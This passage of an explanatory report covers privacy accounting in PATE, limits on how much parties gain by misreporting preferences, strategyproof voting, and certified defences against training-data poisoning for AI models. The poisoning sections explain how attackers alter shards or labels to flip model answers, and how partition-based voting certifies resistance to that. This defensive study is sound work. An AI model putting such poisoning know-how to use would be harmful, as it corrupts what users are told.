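$$\frac{2\lambda}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}.$$

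Papernot, Song and colleagues prove this for every order λ. They also give the rule for converting a Rényi loss into an ordinary guarantee. For any δ the developer chooses, ε is the Rényi loss plus $\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda-1)$. The developer can use whichever order gives the smallest ε. With σ = 100 and δ = 0.00001, a single answer has an ε of about 0.07.

### Adding up over many questions

Simply adding up the ε values at γ = 0.05 gives a total of 10 after 100 labels and 100 after 1,000. Papernot and colleagues start from a better bound. After *T* labels, the process is differentially private with

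$$\varepsilon = 4T\gamma^2 + 2\gamma\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For 100 labels with δ = 0.00001, the two terms are 1.0 and 4.8, so ε is about 5.80. For 1,000 labels with δ = 0.000001, they are 10 and 16.6, and Papernot and colleagues give the total as about 26.

This bound is lower because many answers reveal less than the maximum of 2γ, and some make the party's real data look less likely than an alternative. Over many questions, these opposing effects partly cancel, so the second term grows only with the square root of *T*. The first term covers the average amount revealed per question, which doesn't cancel. In exchange, the developer accepts a small δ for the unlikely case in which most answers shift the odds in the same direction.

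Rényi losses are easier to handle because they add up at any fixed order. In the Gaussian example, 1,000 answers have a total loss of 1,000λ/10,000 = 0.1λ, which converts to an ε of about 2.2, about 33 times the ε of one answer. Both rules still hold if the developer chooses each question after seeing the earlier noisy answers, as in the interactive aggregator.

An ε of 5.80 allows the probability of a given outcome to change by a factor of about 330, and an ε of 26 allows a factor of about 200 billion. Guarantees this weak put almost no bound on how far one party could shift the student as a whole. This is consistent with the calculation for single votes, in which a party could move the result of a 60–40 question by only two percentage points. Small effects on 1,000 labels can add up to a large effect on the full set the student learns from.

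### Why agreement is cheap

The totals of 5.80 and 26 assume the worst-case privacy loss for every question. In the 600–400 vote, the system announces "yes" with probability 99.986%, or 99.985% if one party in the majority switches its vote, so a "yes" reveals almost nothing about that party. A "no" would reveal more, but it happens only about once in 7,300 votes. Data-dependent accounting weights each outcome by its probability.

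Let *q* be an upper limit on the chance that the noise overturns the leading answer, such as the one from the upset formula. Papernot and colleagues prove a bound which, in Rényi form, is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\,\ln\!\left[(1-q)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e^{2\gamma}q}\right)^{\lambda-1} + q\,e^{2\gamma(\lambda-1)}\right].$$

The first term inside the brackets covers the leading answer. Changing one party's data can raise the chance that another answer wins from *q* to at most $e^{2\gamma}q$, so the ratio in that term is close to 1 when *q* is small. The second term covers all other answers and multiplies the worst possible ratio by *q*. As *q* approaches zero, the expression in brackets approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero. The bound applies only when *q* is below $1/(1+e^{2\gamma})$, or about 47.5% at γ = 0.05. The developer uses the fixed charge whenever it is lower than this bound.

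At γ = 0.05 and order 9, the fixed charge is 0.045 per question. For the 600–400 vote, the data-dependent charge is about 0.000035, roughly 1,300 times smaller. If 1,000 questions all had that split, the total ε would be about 1.5 instead of about 20 (with δ = 0.00001). For the 60–40 vote, the data-dependent formula gives about 0.060, which is more than the fixed charge, so the fixed charge applies. A vote therefore counts as "agreement" only if its margin is large compared with the noise. A 60% majority is enough among 1,000 parties but not among 100, and a near-tie is never enough.

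This accounting lowered Papernot and colleagues' total ε from 5.80 to 2.04 for 100 labels on handwritten digits, and from about 26 to 8.19 for 1,000 labels on photographs of house numbers. Papernot, Song and colleagues developed a version for Gaussian noise, which is harder to prove because Gaussian noise has no fixed worst-case ratio. For two of their runs on printed symbols, standard accounting would have given an ε above 8, while theirs gave 2.03 and 0.84.

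The confident aggregator skips most questions without a clear majority, but its threshold check adds a small privacy loss on every question. One party can change the leading count by at most one vote, so the Rényi loss of the check is $\lambda/(2\sigma_1^2)$. With σ₁ = 1,500 for the check and σ₂ = 100 for the vote, this is 1/450 of the fixed bound on the loss from an answer. The check still used a third to a half of the privacy budget in the interactive runs, because answering the questions that passed it added so little privacy loss.

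### Publishing the privacy loss

Data-dependent accounting uses the real votes, so the total privacy loss it produces is itself private information. Suppose a developer asks 250 teachers one question and publishes the exact loss. Someone who knows 249 of the votes could calculate the loss for each way the last teacher might have voted and see which matches the published figure.

One solution is to add noise to the total privacy loss before publishing it, but the right amount is hard to find. With Gaussian noise on the votes, the privacy loss from one question is at most λ/σ². Papernot, Song and colleagues explain that adding noise of about that size to the total would be too little, because replacing one party's data can change its teacher's vote on every question. The total could therefore in principle move by up to λ/σ² per question, and noise large enough to hide such a change would make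 the published figure useless.

They use smooth sensitivity instead, the quantity that Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith developed for medians. Bun and Steinke define it as

$$S(D) = \max_{D'}\; e^{-\beta\, d(D,D')}\cdot LS(D').$$

Here *LS*(*D′*) is the local sensitivity, the most that changing one contribution to *D′* could change the figure. The distance *d*(*D*, *D′*) is the number of contributions that differ, and β controls how quickly the weight given to *D′* falls with distance. Smooth sensitivity changes by a factor of at most $e^{\beta}$ when one contribution changes. If most votes have wide margins, many parties would have to switch before the total became unstable, so the smooth sensitivity is tiny.

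In one run on handwritten digits, 250 teachers considered 640 images and labelled about 283 of them, with a data-dependent ε of about 2.0. The published version would be about 2.5 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.385. The increase of 0.5 accounts for the privacy lost by releasing the figure. The same adjustment raised ε from 4.96 to 5.45 on house numbers and from 0.84 to 1.00 in the interactive run on symbols. Papernot, Song and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some settings with full access to the data, which makes these results somewhat optimistic. The 2016 paper reported raw values of 2.04 and 8.19, without this adjustment for release, and estimated that the noise needed to release them would have a scale below 0.5 and 1.0 respectively.

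A developer can also leak information by stopping when the privacy budget runs out. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, point out that when the running total of privacy loss depends on the votes, the stopping point does too. They say PATE therefore fails the formal definition of private prediction, which covers systems that answer users' queries directly. Their own system sets the number of answers in advance and gives each an equal share of the budget. This avoids the leak, but the system cannot count a smaller privacy loss when the votes agree.

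*Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity* (Chaves, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that smooth sensitivity can also reduce the noise in selecting a winner, for tasks such as building decision trees. Smooth sensitivity does not help with a simple vote count, where the local sensitivity is the same everywhere because one party can always change a count by one vote, whatever the others do.

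### Which parties and data the guarantee covers

Papernot and colleagues state their theorem for a change to one training example, but their proof also covers a change to a teacher's whole shard, because they assume that one changed example could make the teacher vote in any way. The same guarantee therefore holds at the party level, provided that each party's data is in only one shard. Flemings and colleagues set the same condition for their system, in which each user's data may appear in at most one part.

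A party whose data is spread over *k* shards can change *k* votes. In the proof, the threshold moves by up to 2*k* instead of 2, so the guarantee weakens from ε = 2γ to *k*ε = 2*k*γ per question. If a hospital's records are scattered among all 250 teachers, its ε at γ = 0.05 is 25 for a single label, which is practically no protection. Each patient whose records are all with one teacher still has an ε of 0.1.

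With Gaussian noise, moving two counts by *k* votes each raises the Rényi loss to $k^2\lambda/\sigma^2$. Bun and Steinke prove a general rule that gives the same $k^2$ growth for other kinds of noise. After conversion, ε grows slightly faster than *k*. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with σ = 100, ε is about 2.2 for a party in one shard, 4.7 for a party in two, and 31 for a party in ten. The same figures apply to a group of *k* parties that act together, each with its own shard.

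The guarantee does not cover the public model, which can leak its own training data. Flemings and colleagues note that researchers have extracted personal information from GPT-2, a language model trained on public internet text, and they warn developers who build on public models to consider what those models might leak. If a hospital's documents were also in the public model's training data, the student could reveal them no matter how much noise the developer added to the votes. The noise hides how the teachers answered the public questions but not the questions themselves, so a developer who took questions from the parties' own records would expose those records to whoever trains or inspects the student.

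## What is proved about truthful reporting

As McSherry and Talwar observed, limiting a party's influence also limits what it can gain by lying. The possible gain is small for a single question but can be much larger for a student model trained on hundreds of answers. The limit does not give the party a positive reason to tell the truth in either case.

### From privacy to a limit on gain

Suppose a party rates every possible outcome *o* from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and cares about nothing else. Its rating *u*(*o*) is its utility. If the rule is ε-private, every outcome is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times as likely when the party tells the truth as when it lies. Expected utility adds up each outcome's probability times its rating, so the same factor applies to the whole sum:

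$$\sum_o \Pr[o \mid \text{truth}]\,u(o) \;\ge\; e^{-\varepsilon}\sum_o \Pr[o \mid \text{lie}]\,u(o).$$

Write $V_{\text{truth}}$ and $V_{\text{lie}}$ for the two sums. The gain from lying is then

$$V_{\text{lie}} - V_{\text{truth}} \;\le\; (1-e^{-\varepsilon})\,V_{\text{lie}} \;\le\; 1-e^{-\varepsilon},$$

because no expected rating exceeds 1. If the guarantee has a slack of δ, the gain can be larger by at most δ.

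One noisy vote with γ = 0.05 has ε = 2γ = 0.1, so a party can gain at most 0.095 by lying, or 9.5% of the difference between its best and worst outcomes. The lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania use the slightly higher limit ε, and Pai and Roth use 2ε. We can get a lower limit by applying the same argument to the party's dissatisfaction, 1 − *u*(*o*), which shows that the gain is at most $(1-e^{-\varepsilon})(1-V_{\text{truth}})$. Adding this to the limit above and solving for the gain gives $(1-e^{-\varepsilon})/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$, which is 0.05 at ε = 0.1. Whether that is small depends on the stakes. A firm that would earn $10 million if the assistant recommended its product could still expect to gain up to $500,000 by lying.

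With only two possible answers, a party can't gain by voting against the one it prefers, with or without noise. But parties contribute data, and their teachers do the voting. If a clinic's 300 honest ratings are too few to move its teacher away from the public model's answer, the clinic could exaggerate its ratings until the teacher votes for the clinic's preferred answer. This would make that answer more likely, but at this noise level one vote can change the chance of either answer by at most 2.5 percentage points.

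With three possible answers, a party can gain by voting falsely. Suppose 480 parties want the assistant to give its opinion on a political issue, 480 want it to summarise the main views, and 40 want it to decline. Declining is 440 votes behind and has practically no chance of winning. A party that wants the assistant to decline, but would much rather have a summary than an opinion, can vote for the summary and raise the summary's chance from 50% to about 51.2%. If the party rates a summary at 0.9 and an opinion at 0, it gains about 0.011 from the false vote.

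Abstention is a third outcome even when there are only two answers. A party might prefer "yes" to "no" but prefer either answer to an abstention. If "no" is leading and close to the threshold, that party does better by voting "no", because its vote makes an answer more likely. With noise of standard deviation 150 on the threshold check, the vote raises the chance of an answer by about 0.27 percentage points.

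Groups of parties can gain more. Pai and Roth note that when *k* parties change their reports together, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. For ten parties at ε = 0.1, the limit on each member's gain rises from 0.095 to 0.63 (or from 0.05 to 0.46 with the tighter formula). This guarantee is weak, but strategyproof rules in general offer none against collusion.

### Many questions and one student

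Suppose the teachers answer a fixed list of 1,000 questions directly, and a party's utility is the average of its ratings of the 1,000 answers. The party can expect to gain at most 0.095 on each question by lying, so its expected average gain is also at most 0.095, even if it lies on every question. This bound holds even though the total privacy loss from 1,000 answers is far larger than the loss from one.

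The questions have to be fixed in advance. If the system chose later questions based on earlier noisy answers, as the interactive aggregator does, a lie could also affect which questions came up. The party's rating of an answer to one question also can't depend on the answers to the others. If a hospital wants a consistent set of ten triage rules and thinks nine of them are useless without the tenth, an average over questions doesn't describe its utility.

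A per-question average can also understate the incentive to lie. Over 1,000 questions, a gain of 0.095 per question adds up to 95 times the full value of one question. A party has to falsify its dataset only once to collect the gain on all of them, so the effort of lying deters it less when the system answers many questions.

When the developer releases one student trained on all the labels, the party's utility depends on all of them, so the total privacy loss applies. Papernot and colleagues' digit experiment, with 100 labels, had a data-dependent ε of 2.04 and a fixed ε of 5.80. The formula allows a gain from lying of up to 0.87 for the first figure and 0.997 for the second, which is nearly no guarantee. The lower ε also holds only for the votes the teachers actually cast, so a developer who wanted to promise parties in advance a limit on that gain, whatever the others reported, would have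 to use 5.80.

These limits are much higher than they need to be, because ε describes rare outcomes that reveal a lot about one party, while an expected gain depends on typical outcomes. The better measure is the average privacy loss, which is the Rényi loss as the order approaches 1. For one label at γ = 0.05 it is at most 0.005, so for 100 labels it is at most 0.5. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the change in the expected value of any rating between 0 and 1:

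$$V_{\text{lie}} - V_{\text{truth}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{average loss}} \;=\; \sqrt{0.25} \;=\; 0.5.$$

For 1,000 labels with the same noise, the formula gives a limit above 1, which is no restriction. Gaussian noise gives a tighter limit. With σ = 100, the average loss over 1,000 answers is at most 0.1, so the gain is at most 0.22, whereas the corresponding ε of about 2.2 would allow a gain of 0.89. A developer making claims about truthfulness should therefore calculate the average loss instead of relying on the published ε.

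Even 0.5 is a worst case. With two possible answers, a party's vote changes each label with a probability of at most 2.5%, so a lie changes at most 2.5 of the 100 labels on average. The privacy theorem does not cover how much this changes the student's behaviour, which depends on the training method.

### Why every report is nearly optimal

The same inequality explains the drawback that a party loses almost nothing by making a false report. Nissim and colleagues prove that under an ε-private rule with ε below 1, any two reports a party could make give it expected utilities within 2ε of each other, whatever the other parties do. Even submitting random data is therefore approximately optimal.

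In their pricing example, a seller of a digital product chooses a price of 0.5 or 1 to maximise revenue. The seller asks the buyers what the product is worth to them, then sets the price with the exponential mechanism, a private rule from McSherry and Talwar that picks high-scoring options exponentially more often. Every buyer is better off understating the value, because each low report makes the low price slightly more likely.

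For example, suppose 100 buyers all value the product at 1.25, and ε = 0.1. If they are honest, the rule picks the low price 7.6% of the time. One lie raises this to 7.9% and gains the liar about 0.002 on average. If all 100 buyers lie, each lie is still well within the limit, but the rule picks the low price 92% of the time and the average revenue per buyer falls from 0.96 to 0.54.

The same can happen in a vote among three answers. If all 40 parties that want the assistant to decline vote for the summary instead, the summary's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 86%. This arguably improves the result, since 520 of the 1,000 parties prefer a summary to an opinion. But a developer who treats the votes as a record of what the parties want would wrongly conclude that no party wanted the assistant to decline.

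### Making lies costly

Nissim and colleagues' solution is to run a lottery between two rules:

1. With probability 1 − *q*, use the private rule as usual.
2. With probability *q*, choose an outcome at random, ignoring the reports. Then hold each party to whatever choice would be best for it if its report were true.

In the pricing example, the second rule sets a random price. Each buyer must buy if their reported value is above the price and go without if it is below. Buyers who report their true value therefore get the outcome they would have chosen. A buyer who values the product at 1.25 but reports 0.75 misses out when the price is 1 and loses a surplus of 0.25. A buyer who values it at 0.75 but reports 1.25 has to buy at that price and also loses 0.25.

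Let *p* be the chance that the random outcome is one that exposes the lie, and *g* the smallest loss the liar then suffers. Telling the truth is strictly best if

$$q \times p \times g \;\ge\; 2\varepsilon.$$

In the example, *p* is ½ and *g* is 0.25, so *q* must be at least 16ε. This is impossible at ε = 0.1, because *q* would exceed 1. At ε = 0.01, the seller has to set a random price at least 16% of the time and needs ten times as many buyers to keep the private rule as accurate. With more parties, the developer can lower both ε and *q*. Nissim and colleagues show that the expected shortfall from the best outcome shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ for *n* parties.

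Both halves of the lottery are necessary. Suppose the seller can charge 1/*n* or 1 and picks whichever earns more, with a small chance of holding buyers to their reports. If every buyer reports a value of 1/*n*, the price stays close to zero. A buyer who told the truth would push the price up to 1 and lose almost the whole benefit, so a small risk of punishment can't make honesty worthwhile. The private rule keeps the gain from lying small enough for a rare punishment to outweigh it.

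Nissim and colleagues note that other private methods, including subsample-and-aggregate, can replace the exponential mechanism, so a developer could use a noisy vote. The punishment is harder to adapt because it requires each party to have a choice of its own after the shared decision. A developer could occasionally pick two assistant versions at random and give each party the one its reported preferences favour, so that a party that had lied might get the wrong one. This doesn't work if everybody has to use the same assistant. The punishment also reveals information about the reports, because anyone who sees which version a party received learns something about what it said. Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012) point out in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* that the lottery gives up differential privacy for this reason.

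A mechanism can also discourage lying by letting a party's report affect that party directly. Pai and Roth consider parties whose utility depends on both the outcome and their own report, where the honest report is best for every outcome. Approximate truthfulness still holds, and bad lies now harm the party that tells them. In their version of the pricing example, the reported value is binding, so a buyer who overstates it may have to pay more than the product is worth to them. Chen and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a poll on which of two magazines is more popular, where each person receives a copy of the magazine they vote for. A developer might get this effect by letting each party use its own teacher. A hospital that had falsified its records would then get bad advice from its own teacher, whatever the result of the vote.

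A developer could also check some of the reports. Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, turn approximate truthfulness into exact truthfulness by verifying a few parties. If the possible gain from lying is 0.095 and the developer checks one party in ten, the penalty for a lie must lower the liar's payoff by at least 0.95. They suggest this for facts such as income, age or address. A hospital's records could be checked in the same way, but no document shows whether someone really prefers short answers.

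### Parties that care about privacy

A party may lie to keep its views secret even if a rule is both exactly truthful and differentially private. The rule still reveals something, and it may leave a party indifferent between honesty and a lie, so even a small privacy concern can lead the party to lie. Chen and colleagues therefore include the harm from lost privacy in each party's utility. They assume that an outcome does little harm to a party's privacy if it would have been about equally likely whatever that party had reported.

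They prove that a noisy vote between two options can still be truthful. The organiser subtracts one count from the other, adds a single random number to the difference, and announces only the winner. Take any fixed value of the random number and consider a voter who is deciding whether to lie:

1. If the lie doesn't change the winner, it changes nothing the voter cares about. The public sees the same outcome, so the privacy cost is also the same.
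2. If the lie does change the winner, the voter's preferred option loses. The privacy costs of the two outcomes can differ by at most twice the maximum cost of one outcome, so honesty is better if the voter values winning more than that.

Suppose a voter values winning at 1 and has a privacy cost of at most twice the privacy loss. At a loss of 0.1, the cost is at most 0.2, and twice this is 0.4, so the voter will be honest. For someone who cares five times as much about privacy, the figure would be 2, and the theorem wouldn't apply until the organiser added enough noise to reduce the loss to 0.05 or less. (Chen and colleagues call their rule ε-private when the noise has a scale of 1/ε. Switching a vote moves the difference by two, so the loss is really 2ε.)

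Having more voters doesn't make privacy concerns decisive. In a large election split two to one, a single vote has an extremely small chance of deciding the result, but the expected difference in harm to privacy between honesty and lying is just as small, because a lie changes what the public sees only when it changes the winner. On average, the noise leaves the number of voters who get their preferred option less than 1/ε below the maximum, however many people vote.

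The theorem covers one decision between two options, when no voter is indifferent between them and the tally is not published. For choices among many options, Chen and colleagues use a rule with payments. They have to add noise to the payments too, because what a person pays can reveal what they reported.

Pressure from powerful people can have a similar effect to a taste for privacy. *Privacy, Voting, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Momot and Salikhov, 2022) models a firm whose experts vote on a yes-or-no decision and may hide their real views from influential stakeholders. Adding more experts eventually stops helping, because each expert has less effect on the decision and so less reason to risk being honest. The firm can restore honest voting by adding noise to the individual votes and paying a bonus when the decision turns out to be right. In some settings this works better than complete anonymity.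 The bonus requires a right answer that the firm eventually learns, so it suits a vote on a medical diagnosis far better than a vote on how an assistant should discuss politics.

### Exactly strategyproof rules that use chance

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) examines whether randomness can entirely remove voters' incentive to lie. It considers every rule that takes ranked ballots and assigns a probability to each option, and proves that any strategyproof rule must be a random mixture of "unilateral" rules, which depend on only one voter's ballot, and "duple" rules, which can choose only between two fixed options.

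Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice is strategyproof, because a ballot either decides the result or has no effect. In an ensemble, the developer would pick one teacher at random for each question. With 1,000 parties, each would have an influence of exactly 0.1 percentage points, compared with up to 2.5 points with Laplace noise at γ = 0.05. But an answer with 400 supporters out of 1,000 would win 40% of the time, compared with 0.0136% in the noisy vote.

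Another strategyproof rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. An option that would beat every other one head-to-head can win only if it is drawn, which happens two times in three with three options and one time in five with ten. Gibbard also proves that, with at least three options, a strategyproof rule that never adopts an option when every voter prefers the same alternative must be a mixture of dictatorships, which in practice means drawing a ballot at random.

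Gibbard's theorem explains why noisy voting is exactly strategyproof with two answers but only approximately so with three. It is a duple rule when there are two answers, but with three it depends on every party's vote and can choose any answer, so there must be a situation in which a party can gain by voting falsely.

Assuming that voters know less about each other doesn't help much. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) considers voters who think everyone else's preferences are independent draws from the same distribution. If a rule treats all voters alike, satisfies a weak unanimity condition and gives no such voter a reason to lie, it must still be close to drawing a random ballot.

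Truthfulness also doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose 999 parties vote "yes" and one votes "no". If the developer draws a ballot at random and announces "no", everyone learns that somebody disagreed. The chance of announcing "no" was one in 1,000, but it would have been zero without the dissenter, so this method isn't ε-differentially private for any finite ε.

### Approximately strategyproof voting by added noise

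Because exact truthfulness requires giving up so much, Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, allow each voter a small expected gain from lying. They argue that people often won't lie for a tiny benefit, because working out a successful lie takes effort and lying feels bad. This is plausible for someone voting once, but less convincing for an organisation that can automate the calculation and repeat it over thousands of questions. People may also want to influence an AI for reasons other than their own gain, just as players in the ultimatum game experiments may have had other motives.

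Birrell and Pass start with any ordinary voting rule and count, for each option, how many voters would have to change their ballots for it to win. The winner has a count of zero. Their randomised rule chooses each option with a probability proportional to

$$\max\{1-\xi\ell,\;0\},$$

where $\ell$ is the option's count and ξ sets how quickly its chance falls. A ballot can change any count by at most one, so a small ξ keeps every voter's influence small. An option whose count is above 1/ξ can never win. In their example, an election has 100 million voters and three candidates, and no voter can gain more than 0.001 by lying. The rule never elects a candidate who would need more than about 12,000 changed ballots to win, which is 0.012% of the electorate. Close elections become lotteries, however. A candidate who leads by 12,000 votes, which 6,000 changed ballots would overturn, loses about one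 time in three.

This rule is approximately truthful but not differentially private, because a single vote can raise a candidate's chance from zero to slightly above zero. Differential privacy limits the ratio between probabilities, while truthfulness depends on the difference between them. The 600–400 vote is nearly a worst case for privacy, but lying in it gains a voter almost nothing. A developer worried about manipulation but not secrecy can therefore choose from a wider range of noise, including noise that makes some outcomes impossible.

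No kind of noise can make influence arbitrarily small, though, if the rule always follows a unanimous vote. If all *n* parties start by voting for A and switch to B one at a time, the probability of A falls from 1 to 0 in *n* steps, so at least one switch must lower it by 1/*n* or more. Among ten parties, some party can therefore have an influence of at least ten percentage points in some situation, and among 100 parties at least one point. Birrell and Pass prove a matching result for truthfulness. If the permitted gain from misreporting shrinks more slowly than 1/*n* as the number of voters grows, a randomised rule can approximate any voting rule. If it shrinks faster, only Gibbard's mixtures remain, and none of them approximates a simple vote count well.

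A party's uncertainty about how the others will vote can serve the same purpose as added noise. Leung and Lui study deterministic rules in a setting where each party's preferences are drawn independently from some distribution. They prove that many such rules are approximately truthful and private in a sense adapted to this setting, even if some parties lie and others form coalitions. For example, if 1,000 other parties each choose between two options by tossing a fair coin, the chance that one more vote decides the result is about 2.5%, the same as the largest influence in a two-way vote with Laplace noise at γ = 0.05.

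This approach has the advantage of always announcing the real winner, but its guarantee depends on parties not knowing how the others will vote. That assumption may be reasonable for the preferences of 1,000 strangers, but it is much less reasonable for 1,000 teachers that all start from the same public model, because anyone with access to that model can ask it the same questions and predict most of the votes.

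## Guarantees without noise: vote margins and medians

A developer who is concerned about manipulation but not secrecy may not need noise. If each of 100 parties has its own teacher, a 60–40 vote for "yes" stays "yes" even if any nine parties switch sides, and a tenth switch produces a tie. With Laplace noise at γ = 0.05, "no" would win the same vote 27.6% of the time. Without noise, though, one party can still reverse a close vote.

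### Certifying an answer by its margin

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this kind of count to defend classifiers against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds, removes or alters training examples to change a model's answers. Their method (DPA) works as follows:

1. Assign each training example to one of *k* shards with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example's content into a shard number. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder.
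2. Train one classifier on each shard.
3. Have all the classifiers vote on each new question and announce the answer with the most votes. In a tie, the answer that comes first in a fixed order wins.

The shard number has to depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to shards in rotation, an attacker could insert one at the front, shifting every later example to the next shard and changing all the classifiers. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each shard's examples and fix the random numbers used in training. An unchanged shard then produces exactly the same classifier, so inserting or deleting one example can change only one vote.

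Changing one vote narrows the margin by at most two. If the winning answer *c* has $n_c$ votes, it therefore survives any

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. The outer brackets mean rounding down, and the term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ gives an extra vote to a rival that would win a tie. For the 60–40 vote, the formula gives 10 if "yes" wins ties and 9 if "no" does. This number is the answer's certificate. It holds against an attacker who knows everything about the system, because the proof assumes that one changed example can make a classifier vote in any way.

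*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that this assumption can be too pessimistic, since one bad example in a shard may do little damage. The assumption is much more realistic when one party supplies a whole shard, because that party chooses all of its teacher's training data.

In that setting the developer has to assign shards by party, as in PATE, instead of hashing individual records. The certificate then also covers larger changes, because a party with a fixed shard can alter all its data and still change at most one vote. With hashing, Levine and Feizi count an altered example as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may hash to a different shard.

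On a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figure was nine. Photographs are harder to classify, so each classifier needs a larger shard, which leaves fewer votes.

The certificates are larger if an attacker can change only the labels, because every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels, as well as from the labels in its own shard. This raised the certificates to over 600 changed labels for the digits and over 300 for the photographs. Preference data often fits this case, since the developer usually chooses the prompts and responses and the parties supply only the ratings. Each teacher could therefore learn from all the prompts and responses but only one party's ratings.

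DPA's classifiers answer users' questions directly, so an ensemble of 100 needs about 100 times as much computation as a single model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) suggests using smaller models, since each one learns from less data.

### Sharing each party's data among several models

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes a way to get larger certificates from the same data. Suppose 1,000 parties each have too little data to train a model alone. With DPA, the developer could form 100 shards of ten parties each, and the outcome of a 60–40 vote would stay the same even if any nine parties changed their data. With Finite Aggregation, the developer trains 1,000 classifiers, each on ten parties' data, and uses each party's data in ten classifiers.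 As in DPA, each classifier is trained on 1% of the data and each party can affect 1% of the votes.

Now suppose these classifiers vote 600–400 for "yes", and one party's ten classifiers voted six "yes" and four "no". If that party changes its data, it can turn at most six "yes" votes into "no", which narrows the margin of 200 by at most 12. If the same is true of every party, the result survives changes by 16 parties. In the worst case, the parties that change their data are ones whose ten classifiers all voted "yes". Each can then narrow the margin by 20, so the result survives changes by only nine parties, as in DPA.

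The certificate is therefore never smaller than DPA's if the classifiers are equally accurate, as they were in the experiments. Wang and colleagues increased the share of test images they could certify by up to 3.05 percentage points for digits, 3.87 for photographs and 4.77 for traffic signs. These gains are modest and require several times as many classifiers. The developer also has to copy each party's data to several models, so parties that want to keep their data to themselves cannot use the method.

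### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs *n* clean examples to answer a question accurately, then no defence trained on *N* examples can tolerate more than *N*/*n* bad ones, up to a constant factor.

The argument uses two situations that call for different answers but produce different records only 1% of the time. A learner needs on the order of 100 records to tell them apart. But an attacker who can replace 1% of the records can make data from one situation look exactly like data from the other. So the more clean data a task needs, the smaller the share of the records an attacker has to change.

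Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified tasks: matching groups of examples to their labels, memorising unrelated facts, and sorting points into bell-shaped clusters. The conjecture remains unproved in general.

If the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. With *n* examples per shard there are *N*/*n* votes, and if the winner leads by a fixed share of them, the certificate also grows in proportion to *N*/*n*. Finite Aggregation has the same property. But the constant factor can be large. With 10,000 examples and shards of 100, a 60–40 vote survives nine or ten changes, while the conjectured ceiling is on the order of 100.

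The conjecture also suggests that a developer should look for learners that need less data, not for cleverer ways of voting. Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's classifiers on the original images and automatically altered copies of them. This roughly doubled the number of training-data changes DPA could tolerate on photographs and more than tripled it on traffic signs, without lowering accuracy. Starting every teacher from a public model should help in the same way, though the certificate doesn't cover tampering with the public model.

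### Medians and their limits

Margins suit a choice among fixed answers, but many preferences are matters of degree, such as how long a response should be. For these, the developer can take the median, which is strategyproof on a single scale, as in the earlier rating example. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites a classic result that, under the median, no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members, provided that each person likes outcomes less the further they are from that person's ideal.

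Taking the median of each answer can give an inconsistent result when questions depend on one another. Suppose three parties decide what share of a medical answer should go to warnings, background and advice. One wants 60%, 20% and 20%, another wants 20%, 60% and 20%, and the third wants 20%, 20% and 60%. The median for each share is 20%, so the shares add up to only 60%. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that for a broad class of linked questions, no rule can at once be immune to manipulation, treat all participants alike, satisfy a neutrality condition and always give a consistent result.

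Rankings have a similar problem. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, considers voters who want the final ranking to disagree with theirs on as few pairs as possible. With four or more options, no strategyproof rule can treat all voters alike and respect unanimous opinions. For rules that award points by position, there is no limit on how many times better off a voter can be by lying than by voting honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly uses one of these rules, the Borda count.

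The median also ignores differences in how much people know. Hao and Duan study people who report traffic conditions to a navigation app, which can later check the reports against road sensors. They prove that the median's total loss, compared with always trusting the most accurate person, grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their rule gives accurate reporters more weight and keeps them truthful, and its loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. However, a developer asking for opinions never learns a true answer to check them against, as the app does.

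### Strategyproof RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to RLHF. Like PATE, their method fits a separate model to each party's data, but it combines the models' parameters instead of their votes.

As mentioned earlier, an exactly strategyproof method can provably do *k* times worse than the best policy for *k* labelers. Suppose each of 100 labelers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them. They all share the same second choice, worth almost 1 to each, so its total value is almost 100. Any other response is worth almost nothing. An exactly strategyproof rule that follows one labeler picks that person's favourite, with a total value of about 1. If a rule instead chooses between two fixed responses, they might be two that nobody wants. Choosing randomly among such rules doesn't help, because there can be so many candidates for the shared second choice that the rules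 rarely pick the right one. This example is a worst case, and following one labeler would lose little value if the labelers mostly agreed.

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. Each labeler's reward for a response is a weighted sum of *d* known features, such as brevity and sourcing. The labelers differ only in their weights.
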